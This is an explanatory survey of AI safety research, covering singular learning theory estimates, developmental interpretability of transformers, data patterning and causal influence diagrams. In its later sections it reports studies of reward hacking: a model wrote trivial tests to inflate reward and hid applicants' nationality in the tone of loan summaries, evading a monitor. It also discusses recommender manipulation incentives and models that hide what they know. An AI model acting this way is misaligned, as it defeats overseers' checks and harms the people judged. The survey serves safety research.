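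Furman and Lau also rescaled neighbouring layers in opposite directions, which doesn't change what the network computes. The estimate hardly changed as the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. However, they had adjusted the step sizes by hand to match the scaling. A researcher with an ordinary trained network doesn't know the right adjustment and has to rely on a sampler that finds one.

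Estimates are often repeatable. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits 80 times with each of two optimisers, and got values of around 1,000 with little variation. They find it noteworthy that this is such a tiny fraction of the number of parameters. But they used a pull of 100 and chains of only 400 steps, and with these settings a direction with a curvature of 0.01 contributes less than a fifth of what it should. Some of the gap between 1,000 and 1.9 million may therefore come from the sampler, which would produce the same underestimate in every run.

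Changing the settings is a better test than repeating the run. Hitchcock and Hoogland did this with a small language model of about four million parameters, judging by its dimensions. They estimated coefficients for single attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, by varying only that head's parameters. They tried four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over training across a wide range of step sizes, but plain SGLD did not. SGLD could also return plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning.

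Compression offers a check that needs no sampler. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) extends the minimum description length principle, which judges a model by how briefly one can describe the model and the data together. The paper proves that there is a two-part code whose extra length depends on the local learning coefficient when there is a lot of data. This is because, by the volume formula, parameter settings with a loss within 1/n of the minimum occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), so specifying them takes about λ log₂ n bits. For the network with λ = 5,000 and a million examples, this is about 100,000 bits, whereas storing its 20,000 parameters at 32 bits each takes 640,000.

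Urdshals also relates the coefficient to practical compression methods. If networks with lower estimates tolerate more compression, the estimates probably reflect something real about the networks, but this wouldn't prove that they measure λ. Small rounding errors of equal size in all parameters raise the loss in proportion to the sum of the curvatures, which an unfinished sampling chain also measures. A convincing test would need to compare networks that λ and the sum of the curvatures rank differently.

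### Negative estimates and unfinished training

The volume formula assumes that w* is a minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The chain can then keep lowering the loss, as training would. If the average loss ends up 0.02 below its starting value, the estimate in the example with a million data points is about −1,450, although a true coefficient can't be negative.

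A negative estimate is easy to notice, but a positive one can also be too low. If random changes would raise the loss by 0.05 but the chain also finds an improvement of 0.02, the estimate is about 2,170 instead of 3,620. That number looks plausible, but it makes the network seem simpler than it is. Because there is usually more left to improve early in training, this error could make the estimates rise during training even if the network's complexity stayed the same.

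Furman and Lau got sensible results in a case where they knew what to expect. A linear network that starts with very small weights learns in stages, and the rank of its overall matrix increases at each stage. A modified version of the estimate rose whenever the training loss fell to a new level. These stages were already visible in the loss, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't show that it can find stages the loss doesn't reveal.

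When estimates are negative, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull. They warn that smaller steps and shorter chains can leave the region underexplored, and that too strong a pull can obscure the shape of the loss. For troublesome cases they recommend setting the pull's strength, γ, between 1 and 10, with smaller steps and longer chains, but they used γ = 100 in both their handwritten-digit and language-model experiments. They conjecture that the pull doesn't change the theoretical value under suitable conditions, but they haven't worked out those conditions.

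How far the chain should move depends partly on how "local" is defined. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that anyone measuring a local coefficient has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and that the coefficient for a region is the lowest of any point within it. If the chain moves far enough to reach a simpler solution, the estimate may describe that solution instead of the one the researcher wanted to study.

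Random batches can also distort the baseline. Lau and colleagues calculate the starting loss on the whole dataset, but Hitchcock and Hoogland use only the first batch of 500 examples. If the losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch has a standard error of 0.045. Multiplying this by 72,400 gives an error of more than 3,000 in the coefficient. The benchmark errors were much smaller, so the losses in its linear networks presumably varied less, but they may vary more in other networks.

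### Choosing settings without an answer key

On a linear network, a researcher can choose the step size that reproduces the known coefficient. The true coefficient of a language model isn't known, so a researcher may be tempted to choose a step size that gives a smooth curve or puts a jump where they expect it. The curve is then no longer independent evidence for the jump.

Lau and colleagues recommend two checks that don't depend on the result. One is to run the chain until the loss stops rising, since even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is far too low. The other is to calculate how often a sampler with error correction would accept the proposed steps, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. (They advise increasing the step size if the average is too low, but this must be a slip, because larger steps cause larger errors.) These checks can reveal that a chain is unstable or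 still spreading out, but not that it has missed a whole region.

In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues chose the sampler's settings in a calibration run and used them for every network in a comparison, which is better than tuning each curve separately. They also removed negative and diverging estimates by hand, and report that these were too rare to change the curves. Removing them could still bias a comparison if they occur more often for one kind of network. Publishing the number of removed estimates for each network, and the results for several step sizes, would let readers judge this.

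### Rankings, changes and absolute values

A researcher comparing networks with the same architecture needs only a reliable ranking, so a constant error of 20% would do no harm. In the ResNet18 comparison, for example, Lau and colleagues say they can't calibrate their estimates because they don't know the true values, but they still find the relative values useful. Studies of training also need the errors to stay similar from one checkpoint to the next. The timing of a sudden change is probably more reliable than its size, especially if it appears at the same point with several samplers and step sizes.

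Other uses depend on the absolute value, some more than others. If an estimate is 25% too low, the prediction λ/n for a Bayesian learner's excess loss is also 25% too low, which may be tolerable. Calculating which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would favour requires far more accuracy. With 60,000 training examples, an error of 10 in one solution's λ changes the relative probability of the two solutions by a factor of about 10⁴⁸. For the handwritten-digit network, 10 is only 1% of the estimate. Errors that affect both solutions equally would cancel, but the benchmark showed that errors can depend on how degenerate a solution is.

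Timaeus reports having scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters, so the computation seems feasible, but the largest networks with known coefficients in these tests had 100 million parameters and were linear. The small language model that Hitchcock and Hoogland used to compare step sizes was hundreds of times smaller than a billion-parameter model. Long chains also take a lot of compute at this scale, since each SGLD step takes about as much as a training step. This gives researchers a reason to use short chains, which are more likely to measure curvature instead of λ.

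For models of this size, a ranking or a change during training deserves some trust if it persists with different step sizes, stronger and weaker pulls, and longer chains. Absolute values deserve much less trust. In their language-model experiment, Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln 100, although the model had trained on about five billion tokens. In Watanabe's theorem, the n in 1/ln n is the number of training examples, so their estimate would be hard to interpret as the model's true coefficient even if the sampler worked perfectly.

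## Developmental interpretability: studying networks as they train

If changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC) are more trustworthy than its absolute value, an obvious use is to track the LLC of a single network during training. Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network as it trains, began with this approach. Most of the research comes from Timaeus, now part of Resolution.

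### The developmental bet

A finished language model contains many learned mechanisms that share the same parameters, so reverse-engineering it means separating them all at once. Developmental interpretability relies on the hypothesis that these mechanisms form at different times. If they do, researchers could compare the network just before and just after a change and have much less to explain.

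Researchers also have to know when during training to look for new mechanisms. The loss is a poor guide because it averages over all kinds of text, so a new mechanism may barely affect it. Tests of particular skills are more sensitive, but they only cover the skills somebody thought to test. Estimating the LLC doesn't require choosing skills in advance, although a change in the estimate doesn't reveal what the network has learned.

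Researchers hope this work will improve safety because developers could catch an unwanted mechanism while it forms and change the training data in time. The approach fails if the mechanisms that matter form slowly and at the same time as one another, or if they are too small to affect the measurements.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on two networks in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One was a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and about three million parameters. They trained it for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and drew a boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages, and they then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

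| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using earlier text |
| 17,000–50,000 | They found no significant change |

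Previous-token heads and induction heads together form the induction circuit. Suppose a text contains the name Kowalski, which the tokenizer splits into "Kow" and "alski". At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer records which token came just before. When "Kow" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position that followed the earlier "Kow" and copies the token there, so the model predicts "alski". The circuit works even for names that did not appear in training.

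The other network had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression. Each input contained examples of a different linear rule, and the network had to predict the next answer. It first learned to ignore the examples and guess roughly zero, the average answer, and then learned to use them. In its third and fourth stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period the LLC fell, and many weights in the network's final normalisation layer shrank to zero.

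This loss of robustness is a small example of what developers would want to catch, because an ordinary test would have missed it. But the LLC curve showed only that something was happening. Hoogland and colleagues identified the loss of robustness by testing the network on outliers.

Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour after they had drawn the boundaries between stages, so the matches could be coincidental. A network learns so much early in training that almost any division of that period would contain some noticeable change. However, they found no such change in the last stage of either network, and the first four stages of the language model appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. They say that future work still has to establish whether the changes in the LLC and the changes in behaviour are causally connected.

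### Whether the stages are phase transitions

People in this field often call such changes phase transitions, and critics object that the term is now used for any S-shaped curve. In SLT, a phase transition is an abrupt jump like the one in the earlier example, where nearly all of a Bayesian learner's probability moved from solution A to solution B while the number of examples grew by about 3%.

The stages in the language model look quite different. Induction heads formed over a period in which the number of training steps doubled. Such a process can look sudden on a plot because researchers usually show training time on a logarithmic axis, where the interval from 8,500 to 17,000 steps is as wide as the interval from 1 to 2. The flat stretches at either end don't prove much either, since any S-shaped curve has them.

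Hoogland and colleagues write of "developmental stages" and use the Bayesian theory as an analogy, noting that its general connection to ordinary training is not yet understood. They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. They also note that the stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the time axis is logarithmic, and how flat the curve must be to count as level. In three of the five language-model runs, their procedure split the last stage in two.

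The theory also has difficulty with the stages in which the LLC falls. Its standard example is a jump to a solution with lower loss and higher LLC. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, so the theory doesn't rule these stages out. But Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of them an open problem.

The term "phase transition" is therefore too strong for these results. Developmental interpretability can still work without phase transitions, because comparing checkpoints is useful even when a mechanism takes thousands of steps to form. But gradual change would make the comparison harder, especially if several mechanisms in a large model developed over the same period.

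### Measuring one head at a time

A single number for the whole network can't show where a change took place. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore restricted the measurement to one part of the network, one kind of data, or both. If v stands for the weights of one attention head and u* for all the other trained weights, the refined estimate is

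λ̂ = nβ · (E[L′(u*, v)] − L′(u*, v*))

where L′ is the loss on the chosen data. The sampler changes only v, so the estimate measures how precisely the head's own weights have to be set for the model to do well on those data.

Wang and colleagues applied this measure to each of the 16 heads of the same language model throughout training. When they grouped the resulting curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. The two induction heads had differently shaped curves from the other second-layer heads, which mostly predict multigrams, common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them. Among those other heads, the ones with higher values had memorised more multigrams. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads with confidence from the final values alone, which directly supports studying the whole of training.

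Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have higher values on code than on general text, because code is full of repeated names, and that heads that handle phrases of ordinary English would have lower ones. Both predictions were right. The two induction heads had nearly equal values on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. When they disabled that head, the model did worst on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, as they had expected.

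Their most original finding concerned how heads in different layers work together. They trained a one-layer network, which can learn only simple multigrams, and used its predictions as the data. On these data, the refined values of the first-layer multigram heads fell late in training. This was surprising because disabling those heads had suggested that they predicted multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to supplying information to the second layer, which could then predict harder ones.

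They tested this on a second-layer head that helps close brackets. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only where those outputs fed into the bracket head. By the end of training, this hurt predictions for nested brackets, as in "(a (b) c)", but had little effect on simple ones. The change came at about the time the refined LLC had suggested. They named this cooperation between layers the multigram circuit.

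### Whether simpler measurements would do

Wang and colleagues compared their results with those of two older methods. The first, ablation, replaces a head's output with zero, an average, or the head's output on other text, and records how much the loss rises. The second computes the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the curvatures of the loss.

Ablation gave much of the same information as the refined LLC, and it usually takes less computation. When it replaced a head's outputs with outputs from other text, it ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order. It showed more clearly that one first-layer head was unusual for much of training, while the refined LLC better separated one of the induction heads. The sum of the curvatures also partly distinguished the types of head, but its curves were noisier. For the whole language model, this sum showed two of the four stage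 boundaries. In the regression network, Hoogland and colleagues found that curvature measures showed only one of four.

Wang and colleagues treat the partial agreement as reassuring because the two methods work differently: the sum of the curvatures is calculated at a single point, whereas the LLC estimate uses the loss at many nearby points. But their sampler was pulled strongly towards the trained weights (γ = 200, with nβ = 30). By the formula for a simple quadratic loss, a direction needs a curvature of about 7 to contribute even half of what it should, and in flatter directions the contribution is roughly proportional to the curvature. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the sampler's settings.

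A researcher with limited computing power could reasonably start with ablation to sort heads into types. The multigram circuit is a better argument for the refined LLC, which gave the researchers a lead that ablation had not, though they still relied on ablation to confirm it.

### Susceptibilities

Choosing a new dataset for every question is slow. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how each head responds to any small shift in the data. They call this response susceptibility, a term from physics that can describe how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a magnetic field.

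Let φ be a measurement on one head, here the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. Mix a small fraction h of new data into the training distribution. The loss changes from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The sampler draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL), so the shift multiplies the probability of each setting by about

1 − nβh(ΔL − E[ΔL])

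The average of φ then changes by −nβh · Cov(φ, ΔL). Dividing by nβh gives the susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The right-hand side needs only samples from the original distribution. Researchers can therefore use one set of samples for a head to predict its response to many different shifts without retraining the network.

The new data can be a single token in its context. Suppose three random changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the loss on the token "alski" by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. ΔL rises by 0.09, 0.18 and 0.27, so the covariance is 0.0006 and the susceptibility is −0.0006. Changes that raise the overall loss raise the loss on this token even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. If the loss on "alski" had fallen instead, the susceptibility would be positive, and the head would seem to hinder the prediction.

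Baker and colleagues computed these numbers for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, using the three-million-parameter model, and then looked for the main patterns of variation across the heads. The largest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The next largest pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven.

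The pattern is small but unlikely to be noise. If each head fell on one side or the other at random, the right split would appear in both layers only about once in 16,000 tries, and Baker and colleagues found it in all four models they trained. Susceptibilities also correlated very little with the effect of ablation on individual tokens, so they did not just reproduce the results of that simpler method with more computation. However, the researchers already knew which heads formed the circuit, so the result shows only that the method can recover a known mechanism, which is easier than recognising an unknown one.

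### Larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens that drew similar responses from the heads. Their explanation is that tokens which follow their contexts for similar reasons should produce similar responses, provided the model has learned those reasons.

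They found 510 groups. Asterisks used for multiplication were in a different group from those used to mark italics. Variable names such as h, u and y were grouped together when they came after a multiplication sign. A language model labelled the groups, and people checked the labels. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members.

About half of the groups, 259, matched features from sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The overlap is evidence that the groups are real, but it also means that an established tool finds many of the same patterns. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figure, partly because their method puts each token in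 only one group and the features came from a different model, Pythia-70M.

To test whether the results held in larger models, the researchers took the groups of tokens found in the small model and measured responses to the same tokens in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens in a group still had more similar responses than tokens chosen at random, which is good evidence that the structure isn't limited to tiny networks. However, the test started from patterns that a 14-million-parameter model had learned, mostly grammar, punctuation, code and mathematical notation. It can't show whether the method would find things that only a large model learns, and most safety concerns are about those.

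When Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models directly, they found fewer groups, between 241 and 358. Larger models presumably know more, so the method must be missing a lot. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more parameters, that distances become noisier with more heads, and that groups may be less distinct in a model that responds to more patterns. Each head also needs its own set of samples, so studying large models takes a lot of compute. They say that nobody has yet demonstrated the method at the scale of the leading models.

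This work has also moved some way from the original plan to watch structure form during training. Gordon and colleagues look for their groups in finished networks, so they still have to untangle everything at once, which they do by changing the data slightly.

### From observing to steering

If researchers know how a network responds to a change in the data, they can try to choose data that produce a response they want. A related approach traces what a network has learned back to particular training examples. The influence of one example on the model's loss on another is a special case of a susceptibility, in which φ is the loss on the second example. Researchers often calculate influence only for the finished network, but *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) treats it as changing between stages, and reports experiments on a toy model and on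 language models. The timing of an intervention matters because an example that helps a mechanism form may have little effect once the mechanism exists.

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet work backwards from the change they want. Let dh be a list of small changes to the weights of training examples, and dμ the resulting changes in a list of measurements on the network. The susceptibilities form a table χ with

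dμ = χ · dh

To get a desired dμ, they calculate

dh = χ⁺ · dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired result, if any change can.

They first used this to control the induction circuit in new copies of the three-million-parameter model. They used the calculation to choose which tokens to reweight, then trained four models at each of four weights. Induction heads hardly formed at a weight of zero, and formed earlier than usual at weights of two and four. Models with a weight of four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The experiment shows that the calculation finds sensible data, but not that it was needed, because a researcher who knew about induction could have picked out repeated sequences by hand.

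Their other experiment, which is closer to a safety problem, trains a small transformer to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model can therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets, and only its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

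Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of models that had learned the nesting rule and models that had learned the counting rule. Strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))", raised the LLC of the nesting rule but not of the counting rule. A Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal, so adding such strings should favour counting. They also made a set of strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which they expected to favour nesting. They then trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the omitted strings, where a model that checks nesting scores close to 1 and one that counts scores close to 0.

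| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more strings of almost equal counts | 0.497 |

Both changes pushed the models in the intended direction, even though the two rules agree on every string that Wang and Murfet added. This should impress anyone worried that a model might pass every test in training and still have learned the wrong rule. But eliminating the nesting rule was much easier than getting the models to learn it reliably. Even with the most favourable data, the models on average got about half of the omitted strings wrong.

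The successful push towards nesting also worked in a way the researchers hadn't planned. They had meant to make counting more complex, but the added strings lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered it more for nesting. They suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that describes very small ones. A developer steering a large model would also have to make substantial changes, and the side effects might not help.

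The method also needs examples of both outcomes. Wang and Murfet had 30 trained models that ranged from pure counting to correct nesting, and could tell them apart with a simple test. For a leading AI system, a developer would need one version that had learned the intended goal, one that had learned a bad substitute, and a reliable way to tell which was which, and getting all three would already mean solving most of the alignment problem.

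### Reinforcement learning

Developers train AI agents largely with reinforcement learning, which the original theory doesn't cover. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to this case by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the reward the agent's policy earns.

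Much of an agent's experience comes from earlier versions of itself. To estimate the regret of a policy w from an episode τᵢ that an older policy wᵢ produced, they use

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ)

where g(τᵢ) is the regret in that episode and q is the probability that a policy produces it. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the three actions in an episode, the episode counts eight times. The unknown behaviour of the environment cancels out of the ratio, so it depends only on the two policies.

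With this change, Elliott and colleagues prove that the LLC again governs the trade-off between performance and simplicity. The proof treats the episodes as independent once the sequence of older policies is fixed. In real training, each policy depends on what happened in earlier episodes, so the theory is still an idealisation.

They tested its main prediction, that agents should progress from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Their agent had to reach a piece of cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability. Then it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. The regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose at each change.

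In the middle stage, the agent would have looked competent in any test with the cheese in the corner. If training had stopped then, the agent would have learned to go where cheese tends to be instead of to the cheese itself. This illustrates how a preference for simplicity could leave an AI system with the wrong goal. The LLC rose when the agent later changed to the right goal. But anyone could have discovered the problem by moving the cheese, and an observer could not have told from the rising LLC which policy the designers wanted.

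None of these experiments solved a safety problem in a frontier model, and Wang and Murfet claim only that patterning works in simple experiments. A realistic next step might use models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. These would provide the examples of a bad outcome that patterning needs, in models small enough for the sampling to be practical. It would then matter whether data chosen with a small model also steer a much larger one, since a developer can't train a frontier model 100 times to test the data.

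## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives of language-model agents

Developers can draw a causal influence diagram (CID) from a description of the task alone, without the network that the methods of developmental interpretability require. They can therefore draw one before they train anything, and change the task if it would give an agent a bad motive.

### Reading a diagram

A CID consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent tries to maximise. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent sees the fact the arrow comes from before it chooses.

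In the delivery robot's diagram, the state of the bridge and the traffic on the road are chance nodes, and the route is the decision. Arrows run from the bridge to the traffic, from the traffic to the route, and from both the bridge and the route to the utility.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved which motives one can read from the arrows alone when the agent makes a single decision. One is the motive to learn a variable's value. A variable has value of information if the agent could expect more utility by seeing it before choosing. Before it looked at the road, the robot expected a utility of 7 from its best route. If it could see the bridge itself, it would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so the information is worth 1.8.

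To test a graph for this, draw an arrow from the variable X to the decision D. X can have value of information unless

X ⟂ U | D, O

where U stands for the utility nodes that D affects, O for everything else the agent observes, and ⟂ means that the graph leaves no open connection between X and U. A connection can follow a chain of arrows or pass through a common cause, and it closes if D or O includes a node in the middle. The rule is reversed where two arrows meet head to head. There the connection stays closed unless D or O includes the meeting point or something it affects.

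Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts university applicants' grades, with each applicant's high school as an input. If race affects grades only through the school, race has no value of information, because the program already has the school as an input. If the university hides the school from the program, race gains value of information, so the program would have a reason to use any other data that reveal race.

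The other important motive is to change something. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if it can raise its utility by influencing X. Formally, for every optimal policy there is some decision d with

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where o is what the agent observes, and U(X_d) is the utility if X took the value it would have after decision d while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects. The graphical test is that a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node:

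D → … → X → … → U

The robot would benefit from opening the bridge, but no arrow leads from its route to the bridge, so it has no instrumental control incentive for the bridge. Everitt and colleagues say such a variable has only value of control.

The test is much more informative when it finds no path, because then no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If there is a path, some numbers would create the incentive, but the real ones might not. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph can't show how strong an incentive is.

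### A recommender that changes its users

Their main example is a system that chooses posts for a user and tries to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. This gives the path

posts → opinions → clicks

and the system therefore has an incentive to change opinions.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of apolitical posts and 20% of political ones. A long run of political posts makes the user angry, after which they click on 50% of political posts. The policy that gets the most clicks in the long run is to show political posts. If the posts stayed political but the user's opinions were what they would have been after apolitical posts, the click rate would be only 20%. The system's success therefore depends on changing the user, as the formal definition requires.

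Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Opinions no longer affect the reward, so the path disappears. In the example, apolitical posts now earn the system more reward, with a predicted click rate of 30% against 20%, but the company gets only 30 clicks per hundred posts instead of 50.

The redesign depends on the prediction model. The system still has an incentive to get high predictions, so it will favour posts that the model overrates. The model also has to predict what the original user would click on. If the company retrains it every month on users whom the recommender has already influenced, posts can again raise future rewards by changing opinions.

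Removing the incentive doesn't remove the effect either. Another user starts out clicking on 35% of political posts. The redesigned system shows this user political posts because the user's original preferences favour them, and the user still becomes angry. The system gains nothing from the anger but has no reason to avoid causing it. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition ignores such side effects, even if every optimal policy produces them.

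Penalising any change in opinion, an obvious remedy, would add an arrow from opinions to utility and give the system an incentive to keep opinions fixed. The system might then hide good arguments from someone who would otherwise have changed their mind. A developer therefore has to decide which influences on a user are acceptable, since the graph doesn't show this.

### Where a language model makes its decision

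The theory applies easily to a recommender that picks one set of posts. But for a language model, the decision node could reasonably go in several places, and the incentives depend on which one the modeler chooses.

| Decision | Utility | Paths through the world |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted token during pretraining | Low loss on the token that comes next in a fixed text | None, because the prediction can't change the text |
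| One action by an agent during reinforcement learning | Total reward for the episode | Through every later state that affects the reward |
| The choice of a whole policy by the training process | Average reward over training | Through anything the policy can influence during training, including the scorer |

Everitt and colleagues allow the diagram's single decision to be the choice of a policy, which is probably the easiest reading to defend for a trained network. The diagram then describes what training selects for, without assuming that the network has a utility function. It doesn't establish what the network will do after training.

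Modelling the decision as a single action is more useful for designing a training method, because developers can choose how much of the future counts towards each action's reward.

### Cutting the path to later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used this idea against reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers wouldn't want. They were concerned with hacks that take several steps, in which an early action sets up a later payoff. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action a in state s to increase

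r(s, a) + expected later rewards

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead increases

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

In the diagram for ordinary training, arrows lead from an action through later states to later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has control incentives on all of these later states and rewards, and that MONA removes them. (They also list an incentive on the current state, but the agent presumably can't influence a state it is already responding to.) Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

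The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a programming task, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. MONA led to lower measured reward but better code. The pattern held over ten runs with each method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

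In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned of an extremely low margin for an otherwise identical English teacher. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 under both ordinary training and MONA. When the researchers swapped nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

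A variant of the loan experiment supports the causal explanation. The researchers based the approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision. Training was still short-sighted, but the summary could now affect its own approval through that decision, and the hidden signals came back. To prevent them, approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible rather than on how it turns out.

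However, in one experiment on the same task, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it. They think it already tended to avoid the subject, which limited what it tried during training. A prediction based on the diagram and the reward would have been wrong.

MONA stops an agent from learning good strategies as well as bad ones if the overseer can't see why they work. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert players at first. It also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step, such as code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Shorter steps leave less room for such hacks, but give the overseer more steps to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of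 early 2025, whose hacks they expected developers to detect and fix. They designed it for later systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

### Whether the trained model pursues the utility in the diagram

From the beginning, CID researchers wanted their concepts to predict behaviour. For this reason, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) restricts control incentives to variables that the agent can influence. But a prediction about an optimal agent applies to a trained model only if the model pursues the utility in the diagram reasonably well. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only stops training from rewarding multi-step hacks. A model might still attempt them because of a character it acquired some other way.

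*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) uses CIDs to make part of this problem precise. It considers an AI system that answers questions about the weather from station reports. The system's developers see the same reports but have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback about sunshine can depend only on what they infer.

Suppose the developers' inferences are correct throughout training. A system that honestly says whether it believes the sun was shining and a system that says whatever the developers would infer both earn full reward. If a sensor later fails and only the system notices, the honest system accounts for the fault, while the other gives the wrong answer that the developers expect.

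Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee that the system is honest, even when the diagram and all the training feedback are correct. The theorem applies to a strategy that does not favour some "robustly capable" agents over others, where robustly capable agents are those that maximise the training utility under every change in the environment. It does not establish how likely the dishonest outcome is, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the network.

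A model may also pursue the right goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal they have been given. For a task with total reward R, they define

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀])

where R₀ is the reward from random actions and R_c is the best reward the model could get with its actual abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing its best.

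In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a standard error of 10%. The model could measure as often as it liked. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair has an average total height of 15 cm, and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, but it averages only 16.2 cm. It has then achieved 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm improvement over a random pair, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

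Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by having it estimate one block's height as a separate task. They then simulated 10,000 towers with measurement errors of the same size. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and built a poor tower without doing so.

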